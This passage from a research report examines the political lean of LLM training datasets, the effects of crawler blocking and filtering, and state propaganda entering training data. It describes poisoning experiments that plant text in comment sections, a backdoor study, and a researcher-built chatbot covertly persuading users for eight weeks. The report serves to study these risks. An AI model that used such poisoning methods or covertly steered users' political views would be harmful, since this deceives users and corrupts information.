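| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
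| Preference data | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Between 94% and 98% of the documents in each dataset were labeled neutral, which covers both centrist political writing and text with no politics. But when the researchers sorted a sample of neutral documents by topic, most were about subjects such as cancer research, sports seasons and online services.

Many political documents are not news. Left-leaning documents are often about renewable energy, affordable housing or minority rights, while right-leaning ones are often about taxation, gun laws or Christianity. The federal government and China are common topics in both.

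*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) used a different method and found a similar lean in C4, Google's 2019 dataset. Language models annotated text on 15 sensitive topics while playing people with different political outlooks. C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as abortion and gay rights but was fairly balanced on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues, however, found a left lean on economics in their RefinedWeb sample, where 1,153 documents opposed free-market policies and 397 supported them. Because the two studies got different results on economics and define their topics differently, the left lean on economics is less certain than the one on social issues.

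### How far to trust the count

Random sampling adds little uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio is 1.73 to 1.82. Classifier errors matter more, and the interval does not account for them.

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated for slant. It missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from the Dolma data, it missed 19% of the left-leaning documents and 11% of the right-leaning ones. Because it misses more left-leaning documents, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table. Correcting only for missed documents would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

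False alarms are harder to assess, because the test on Dolma documents included no neutral ones. The classifier found a lean in 14% of the news articles that people had rated neutral. The error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier found a lean in only 6% of Dolma 3. But there are so many neutral documents that even a small error rate matters. If the classifier mislabelled just 1% of them, those errors would make up about a sixth of the documents in which it found a lean.

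The classifier's instructions may lead it to mislabel some neutral documents as left-leaning. They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the ordinary legal name, so the classifier might label a page of inheritance advice as left-leaning. Such errors could explain the left's entire lead in Dolma 3 only if the classifier labeled nearly 2% of neutral documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning. That is possible but unlikely, and it would not explain the much larger lead in the post-training data.

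The study also counts a two-line post and a long essay as one document each, whereas a model learns from every token. If right-leaning documents are longer on average, the left's lead is smaller when measured in tokens than in documents.

### What the large news sites supply

To check the classifier, Ceron and colleagues looked at where documents came from. They labelled each of the 94 most visited US news sites of 2019 by whether people had rated more of its articles left or right, which gave 74 left-leaning sites and 20 right-leaning ones. Documents from the left-leaning sites made up 1.34% of RefinedWeb and 1.09% of Dolma 3, compared with 0.22% and 0.20% for the right-leaning sites.

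Left-leaning sites therefore supplied about six times as much as right-leaning ones in RefinedWeb and more than five times as much in Dolma 3. Most of that gap exists because there were more left-leaning sites. The average left-leaning site supplied about 1.6 times as much as the average right-leaning site in RefinedWeb and about 1.5 times as much in Dolma 3.

The uneven list isn't necessarily a flaw. The 94 sites were chosen for their traffic, and if most large American news sites lean left, a dataset that includes them will too. But the list would be misleading if conservatives publish mainly on smaller sites that it leaves out. The labelling rule is crude because it ignores neutral articles. A newspaper with 500 neutral articles, 11 left-leaning articles and 10 right-leaning articles counts as left-leaning.

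The researchers describe this check as classifier-free, but they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked left or right. The check therefore confirms the direction of the lean but is not fully independent of the classifier.

The same restriction allows an estimate of how much of the political text comes from large news sites, one of the main unknowns in the dispute over blocking. The 94 sites supply about a third of the politically slanted documents in RefinedWeb, about a fifth of those in Dolma 3 and only 2% of those in Dolmino 3. Most political text in these datasets comes from smaller news sites and the rest of the web, where blocking is less common, so most of the slanted documents would remain even if the largest newspapers withdrew completely.

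### Looking for the effect of blocking

Two of the four pre-training datasets, the Pile and RefinedWeb, are too old to show how blocking crawlers affects training data. EleutherAI released the Pile around the end of 2020. The RefinedWeb paper appeared in June 2023, two months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, and only about 3% of websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler in September 2022. The left lean in these datasets, and in C4, reflects the web before many publishers blocked crawlers. Dolma 3 came out in 2025, so it can include pages collected after blocking spread, alongside many older ones.

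Dolma 3 has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than either the Pile or RefinedWeb, as PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good would predict. Their explanation, that left-leaning publishers blocked crawlers, fits the underlying figures less well. Left-leaning documents make up 3.84% of Dolma 3 and 3.13% of RefinedWeb, but blocking should have made their share smaller in Dolma 3. The ratio is lower because the right-leaning share is proportionally larger still, at 2.17% against 1.38%. The 20 right-leaning news sites don't explain that larger share, since their own share is slightly smaller in Dolma 3.

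Curation could explain the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes sorting web pages into 24 topics, dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers, then filtering by quality and changing the weight of different topics. Giving more weight to a topic that conservatives write a lot about would lower the ratio even if no website had changed its rules.

The ratio also differs between two datasets from the same developer. For Olmo 2, whose pre-training data date from late 2024, Ceron and colleagues counted about 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio fell to 1.77 in the other Olmo dataset within about a year. Both datasets came out after blocking had become common, so if the researchers classified them in the same way, the fall more likely comes from a change in sources and weights than from new blocks.

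To isolate the effect of blocking, researchers would need to process an old crawl and a recent one in exactly the same way. They could then track a fixed list of outlets and compare those that began blocking CCBot with similar outlets that did not. If the amount of text from the blocking outlets fell more, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much text blocking removed.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb that came from crawls in 2020 and 2025, both of which had been through the same filters. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the share of text from strongly right-leaning sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share from strongly left-leaning sources rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. The paper does not give the denominator, but it must be the text from rated outlets, or something close to it, because news is too small a part of the web to supply two fifths of a dataset.

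The shares of strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning text therefore both grew at the expense of the middle. The right-leaning share grew slightly more, so the ratio of left to right fell from 0.98 to 0.90. But the left grew more when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted websites by the party of the people who shared them. The share of text from sites with strongly Democratic audiences was 54.6% higher after 2023 than before, compared with 43.5% higher for sites with strongly Republican audiences and 11.3% lower for balanced sites. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the combined growth of the two partisan groups between 2020 and 2025 at only 12.1% and do not explain the difference, so the size of the change is doubtful.

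Both measures show a shift away from moderate sources, which matches the pattern of blocking, since blocking is strongest among moderate sites. Only one measure shows a shift from left to right, and that shift is small. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused either shift. They did not compare sites that began blocking with sites that stayed open, and Common Crawl may have changed which sites it visits for other reasons.

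Their near-even split between strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning sources is compatible with the left's lead in Ceron and colleagues' counts. It suggests the lead comes mainly from moderately left-leaning outlets and pages that aren't news.

### Reliability and quality filters

The other half of the February claim is that the available text is less reliable. Counts of left-leaning and right-leaning documents do not test this, but FineWeb offers some evidence on it. The share of its tokens from outlets that MBFC rates high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 crawl to 0.26% in the 2025 crawl. Crawler blocking could plausibly explain a fall of that size, since more than half of such outlets barred GPTBot by September 2025 and many publishers also bar CCBot.

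This is the best support for the February report in the dataset studies, but it covers only one side of the comparison because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report whether text from outlets with low factual ratings grew. The finding also depends on MBFC's judgement. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) objects that academics often treat these ratings as data without mentioning the extensive interpretation behind them. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with NewsGuard's separate ratings.

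Developers' quality filters usually select pages for how they read, not for whether they are true. For FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model score about half a million passages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a smaller model to predict these scores and kept passages rated 3 or higher. Such a filter might keep a clear, confident article with false health claims and drop an accurate report of a council meeting.

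Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures suggest that such a score is a poor guide to the loss of reliable news. They used FineWeb-Edu's scoring on samples from every FineWeb crawl since 2015. The share of text that passed averaged 8.3% before 2022 and has averaged 9.7% since. A developer who watched only this score would think the web was improving, even as text from the most factual outlets became scarcer. Some of the highly rated text is also disappearing from new crawls. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025.

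Stricter filtering may remove news of every kind. Slanted documents from the 94 large news sites make up 1.3% of Dolma 3 but 0.12% of Dolmino 3, the more selective collection that Olmo 3 is trained on last. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is nearly the same in both. Dolmino 3 includes some different sources, so filters may not be the only reason for the drop. If other developers also use little news in this last stage, the reliability of news sites will matter less there than in the main dataset.

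Filters can also have opposite effects on different datasets. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 small models that differed only in their pre-training data. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by one widely used quality filter, raised a measure of social stereotyping by 3.7 percentage points for one source of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. The test covered stereotypes about groups such as women and ethnic minorities, not politics or accuracy, but its results are still a reason not to assume that a filter that helps with one dataset will help with another.

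A simple, direct test would be to run each filter on pages from outlets with high and low factual ratings and report how many pages of each kind the filter keeps. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's published figures do not include such a comparison.

### Whether models share the politics of their data

A dataset's political lean matters to users only if models trained on it show the same lean. Ceron and colleagues looked for a connection by scoring datasets and models on the same eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection.

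GPT-5.4 mini classified each political document in the datasets by whether it supported or opposed a policy. A dataset's score on an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, for a score of 0.36 on a scale from -1 to 1.

To test the models, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in six wordings with twelve sets of instructions, and repeated every version 30 times. The 2,160 answers per statement show whether the model's position stays the same when the wording changes.

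The models' scores closely matched those of their training datasets, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in line. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and between 0.91 and 0.96 for the Olmo 3 models and their datasets. The exception was Pythia, whose correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which is not statistically significant with only eight issues. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and it slightly favoured restricting migration, although the Pile leans slightly the other way.

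Ceron and colleagues say that this does not establish causation. One difficulty is that the pre-training datasets are so similar. Across the eight issues, their scores have an average correlation of 0.96, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Falcon 2 would therefore match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, although it was never trained on the Pile. The result shows that the models' politics resemble those of web text in general, but it can't show that a model follows the particular mixture its developer chose.

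Correlation also doesn't measure how far left a dataset or model is overall. If a dataset scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three left-wing policies and a model scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation would be perfect even though the model would be much further left. So if blocking shifted the dataset modestly, the correlation could stay the same.

### Training models on partisan text

Experiments can test whether training text changes a model's political leaning by training copies of the same model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, making six collections of about the same size. They then continued pre-training a separate copy of each model on each collection and measured its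 position on the political compass.

Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in its own direction. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale, which runs from -10 to 10, to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most of the other shifts were small.

Training on news changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, compared with 1.60 for Reddit, and its economic score by 0.61, compared with 0.90. The news came from established outlets, whose slant is probably milder than that of partisan forums. A model may therefore learn more of its politics from forum posts than from the newspapers that block crawlers, which would weaken any argument that depends on news sites.

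A newer paper, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects in modern chatbots. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on Wikipedia articles about 52,304 subjects, and another on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok generates. Both copies then debated simulated users, and the researchers recorded how often each accepted a user's argument.

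After training on Wikipedia, the smaller version of Qwen3 was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. For a version four times as large, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The training text must have caused the difference, since the model, subjects and debates were the same, but its style may have contributed as well as its politics.

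*From Data to Model in Bias* also reports that training models further on web text can pass the text's political lean on to them. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that training data affect a model's politics.

These experiments don't show that blocking has a noticeable effect. Each of Feng and colleagues' partisan collections came entirely from one side, and Elbouanani and colleagues replaced one encyclopedia with another. Blocking, by contrast, changes the proportions within the small political part of an enormous dataset. The experiments also added the partisan text at the end of training, when it may have more influence than the same text scattered through trillions of tokens. A closer test would be to train two models from scratch, one on a full crawl and one on the same crawl without the sites that now block CCBot, and then ask both the same political questions.

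### What post-training adds

Ceron and colleagues could examine every training stage for only one of the three model families, Olmo 3. About 2.5% of its post-training documents are political, compared with an average of 5.4% in the pre-training datasets, but the political documents in post-training lean much further left. The example dialogues take significantly stronger positions than the pre-training text on five of the eight policy issues, and the preference data do so on three.

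Olmo 3's political positions leaned the same way at every stage of training and mostly grew stronger. The correlation between its positions and its training data rose slightly, from 0.91 at the end of pre-training to 0.96 after training on example dialogues. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its political leaning in pre-training and that post-training amplified it.

Some of the lean in the dialogues may come from efforts to make the model polite. Common topics include avoiding stereotypes, respecting diversity and living sustainably. The classifier is instructed to count support for social justice as a sign of a left-leaning document, so it may label a reply left-leaning for declining to repeat an ethnic stereotype, even though that is hardly political campaigning.

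Training a chatbot to be more truthful may also unintentionally shift it left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Reward models trained to score true statements above false ones also tended to score liberal statements above conservative ones. The researchers had removed explicitly political content from the training examples, and differences in writing style explained little of the lean.

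Other research suggests that post-training matters more than pre-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions by describing incidents between two countries and asking which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from no clear preference in its base version to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 in its chat version.

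Yahia and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about social stereotypes. They tested more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. In one small Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, and post-training changed it little.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, a task that suits a base model. Bladon and Bent asked for a judgement, which base models are not trained to give, and they accept that their test could have missed hidden preferences. Tam found that partisan patterns remained inside Llama after its answers had become balanced, which fits this explanation. Pre-training may supply a range of associations, while post-training influences which of them appear in an answer.

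Neither study examined the American left and right, so the evidence on that point comes mainly from Olmo 3. Its post-training worked against any rightward shift that blocking may have caused. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good conceded that post-training might do this. But other developers could write their example dialogues differently, and Qwen 2.5 shows how far post-training can move a model.

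## Whether outsiders can use training data to manipulate models

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good also describe AI training data as "vulnerable to ongoing manipulation". That phrase covers three problems. Blocking can skew a dataset without anyone intending it. A government or campaign can publish text hoping that models will learn from it. And a chatbot that gives slanted answers may change its users' opinions. Each problem requires separate evidence, because propaganda can enter a dataset without affecting a model, and a model can give slanted answers without persuading anyone.

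The best evidence of political influence through training data involves text that the Chinese state wrote for human readers. Researchers have also found text in web archives that its publishers probably intended for machines, but the evidence that this text has changed commercial models is much weaker.

### Chinese state media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six linked studies to ask whether governments that control the press also influence chatbots. They began with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with those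 articles.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who excluded official Chinese sites would have kept most of the matching documents.

The matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers counted copies of state text on any site but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. But pages from two official Chinese domains also outnumber Wikipedia's by about 41 to 1, so the imbalance doesn't depend on how they counted copies.

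Commercial developers keep their datasets secret, so Waight and colleagues checked whether commercial models had memorised such text. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its original data, and continued pre-training copies of it on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other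 two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in English.

If commercial models learn from state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants choose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party produced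 the same pattern.

The last study covered 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Compared with their answers in English, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where press freedom was low, and similar or less favourable where it was high.

Waight and colleagues say that no single study proves their claim, because each has other possible explanations. CulturaX may differ from the datasets that commercial developers use. Memorised phrases show that a model was trained on a text, but not that the text changed its answers. The Llama experiment may be a poor imitation of commercial training. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state direction. The 37-country pattern is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues argue that state control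 of the media best explains all six results together.

The argument is convincing for China, partly because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news about similar events. A general tendency of Chinese writers to favour their country wouldn't explain that difference. But a model's national origin doesn't reliably predict its politics. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) found that a model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant model tested to Russian disinformation in Russian, while one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly.

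Waight and colleagues also believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Their results show that an institution with great power over the media can affect models, but they don't show that a smaller organisation could do so deliberately.

### Text written for machines

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's likely aim was to influence chatbots, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming", and that the network's articles were probably flooding training data.

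In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), attributes this to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard as referring to "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots drew on pages they looked up live.

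*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the Common Crawl archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The 40,000 pages equal only 0.002% of the pages in a single monthly crawl. DFRLab couldn't properly test whether models had absorbed them, because it used Llama 3.1, whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

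DFRLab's tests with older propaganda had mixed results. When researchers gave Llama the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons research in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab says the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers, but these results don't support so strong a conclusion.

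*LLMs grooming or data voids*, by the main critics of the grooming theory, reports a test of four chatbots. The test was run from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025 and used 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. The paper classes 21 of the 416 answers (5%) as supporting a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

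The critics blame "data voids", topics with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate the search results. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Their low rates suggest that ordinary users seldom encounter this material. They are weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can exploit a data void. Lawfare describes how false stories can spread through fringe outlets until they dominate what chatbots find on a subject. The test was also small, and it provides little evidence about training data because links in an answer usually come from a live search.

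Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied training more directly in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated placing text in public comment sections and estimated that it would reach the final dataset from about 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl. That is a large amount, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But the estimate assumes that someone posts on every page with comments, and a real campaign would reach far fewer.

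The researchers then trained small models on web text mixed with planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). That model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without the planted text. After both models were trained on ordinary example dialogues, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. With a hundredth as much planted text, the gap was 11.2 points before that training and 2.3 afterwards.

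Post-training may therefore remove much of the effect of planted text. But commercial models are far larger than these, and findings about preferences between companies may not apply to political attitudes. Graf and colleagues also used only one set of filters and didn't post anything on real websites, where spam protections could lower the estimate. They expect models in languages with less text online to be more vulnerable, because a manipulator can supply a larger share of that text.

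DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. As Graf and colleagues explain, the study concerned backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. It doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's politics.

Some developers already filter out propaganda. TildeOpen's developers, for example, removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data. But blocking known outlets doesn't catch propaganda that appears elsewhere. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too.

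### Whether this applies to American outlets

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of content, expresses its main ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country.

American partisan outlets clearly fail the language condition, since English supplies more training text than any other language and people write it all over the world. Liberal and conservative outlets repeat stock phrases, but they contradict each other and cannot remove each other's articles. China's government, by contrast, can coordinate what newspapers publish and censor the replies. Waight and colleagues found that models did not favour governments in the local languages of countries with a free press, which also suggests that competition limits this kind of influence.

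Free access is one part of the Chinese case that also applies to the United States. State-owned outlets often have no paywall because they don't depend on readers' money, and American partisan sites are also more open than mainstream newspapers. This supports the February report's concern about access, but an outlet that is open to crawlers still lacks the Chinese state's volume of text and control over rivals.

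An American campaign would have a better chance with a narrow subject. A candidate for a state legislature may appear on only a few dozen web pages, so a few coordinated sites could supply most of the text about them. But a model might learn little from so few pages, and the same sites could influence a chatbot's answers much sooner through live web search.

### American attempts to influence chatbots

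Nobody appears to have documented a US party, campaign or partisan outlet planting text to change what models learn in training. In the closest case, in August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The firm's contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified at least 11 such sites, all of which disclose that Clock Tower X runs them for Israel. Its reporters couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) carries an investigation by the news site Drop Site. Drop Site puts the contract at $46.5 million and says most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month. Disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot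 answers and training data believe the campaign is working. Both reports could be right, since a chatbot can repeat a site's claims without citing it. But finding the sites' text in training data wouldn't by itself show that it had changed a model's answers.

Israel has paid for at least one other project of this kind. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes US filings that include a $900,000 invoice for developing it.

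Some American political groups openly try to shape chatbots' answers about candidates. American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group, publishes its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots can easily search, according to the news site NOTUS. More than a dozen strategists interviewed six months before the 2026 midterms indicated that such work was still rare. Run for Something, which supports progressive candidates, offers a tool that suggests wording and code to help chatbots find a candidate's website, Stocktonia reports.

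These methods resemble ordinary search engine optimisation and mainly affect live answers, although crawlers could later collect the same pages for training. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* advises campaigns to stop using robots.txt to block AI bots. If many campaigns follow this advice while newspapers keep blocking the bots, crawlers will have easier access to candidates' claims than to reporting that checks them.

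### Whether slanted answers change minds

A manipulator who changes a chatbot's answers still has to persuade its users. Two early experiments suggested this was possible. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), three models that favoured Joe Biden moved voters towards him after five exchanges, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the models' political lean or some other trait was responsible. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that Democrats who used a conservative-leaning model became more supportive of conservative positions than Democrats who used a neutral one.

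Later experiments measured the effect more precisely, usually by telling chatbots to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 study in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

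In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

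During the first four weeks, the researchers had also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view of it to some and a balanced view to others. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale or in standard deviations (SD), which measure a shift relative to how much opinions normally vary.

| Experiment | What the chatbot did | Effect at the end | Effect later |
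|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Tried to persuade | About 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Tried to persuade | 12.9 points | 1.9 points in September 2026 |
| 2024 US election study | Supported the candidate the user opposed | Almost 4 points for Harris voters, 2.3 for Trump voters | Weaker, but still present after a month |
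| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 0.36 SD | Not given |
| Velez and colleagues | Gave a favourable view of social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.034 SD | Not given |

The US election study found smaller shifts than the experiments on policy issues, perhaps because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* says about a third of the effect in such election studies lasted a month. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

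Velez and colleagues estimated that one open conversation would shift a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The margin of error for covert persuasion runs from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one, so its effect could be zero.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert persuasion group never saw a mention. Even among people who received the arguments because they were in that group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD. Participants in the group were also more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*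 links perceived bias to weaker persuasion, so a chatbot may lose influence if users notice its bias.

The social media test is the closest match to a slant learned from training data, because it compared one-sided answers with balanced ones on a subject that people were already discussing. Its effect was about half that of the openly persuasive conversation, and 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. But the researchers told the chatbot to be favourable, which probably produced a stronger slant than blocking would.

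How much a slant matters also depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people mostly want information and ask for more of it near elections.

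Factual answers can still mislead people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded best when they gave many facts and pieces of evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Velez and colleagues tested a single issue for eight weeks, whereas a slant from training data could affect many subjects for as long as people use the model. They expect a broad slant to be easier for outside auditors to detect. They add that an effect as small as the one they measured could matter in a close election.

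## Accuracy, balance and disclosure: the remedies proposed

Accuracy and balance conflict when the evidence on a political question favours one side. A chatbot can set out the case for and against compulsory childhood vaccination, but it would mislead its users if it gave equal weight to the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism.

Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute draws the same line as Hall, asking for accuracy on facts and neutrality on "lawful normative views". That rule is hard to apply. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that the government buys to be truthful and neutral. It also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Social scientists study both concepts, so a chatbot that accurately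 summarised their research could be truthful and still violate the order's neutrality requirement.

Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics, objects to treating a left lean as a fault. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes Hagendorff as saying that researchers who do so are "actively arguing against AI alignment", because developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. His argument is strongest where a left-leaning answer follows from one of those aims, as when a model declines to demean a minority. It is weak on tax rates or school vouchers, where being honest doesn't require siding with either party.

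### The charge of "bothsides-ism"

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good call AI "Bothsides-ism" a new category of risk and cite Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) as evidence. Citing unnamed critics, they warn that Anthropic's approach could encourage false equivalence, such as "presenting vaccine science and anti-vaccine claims with equal depth".

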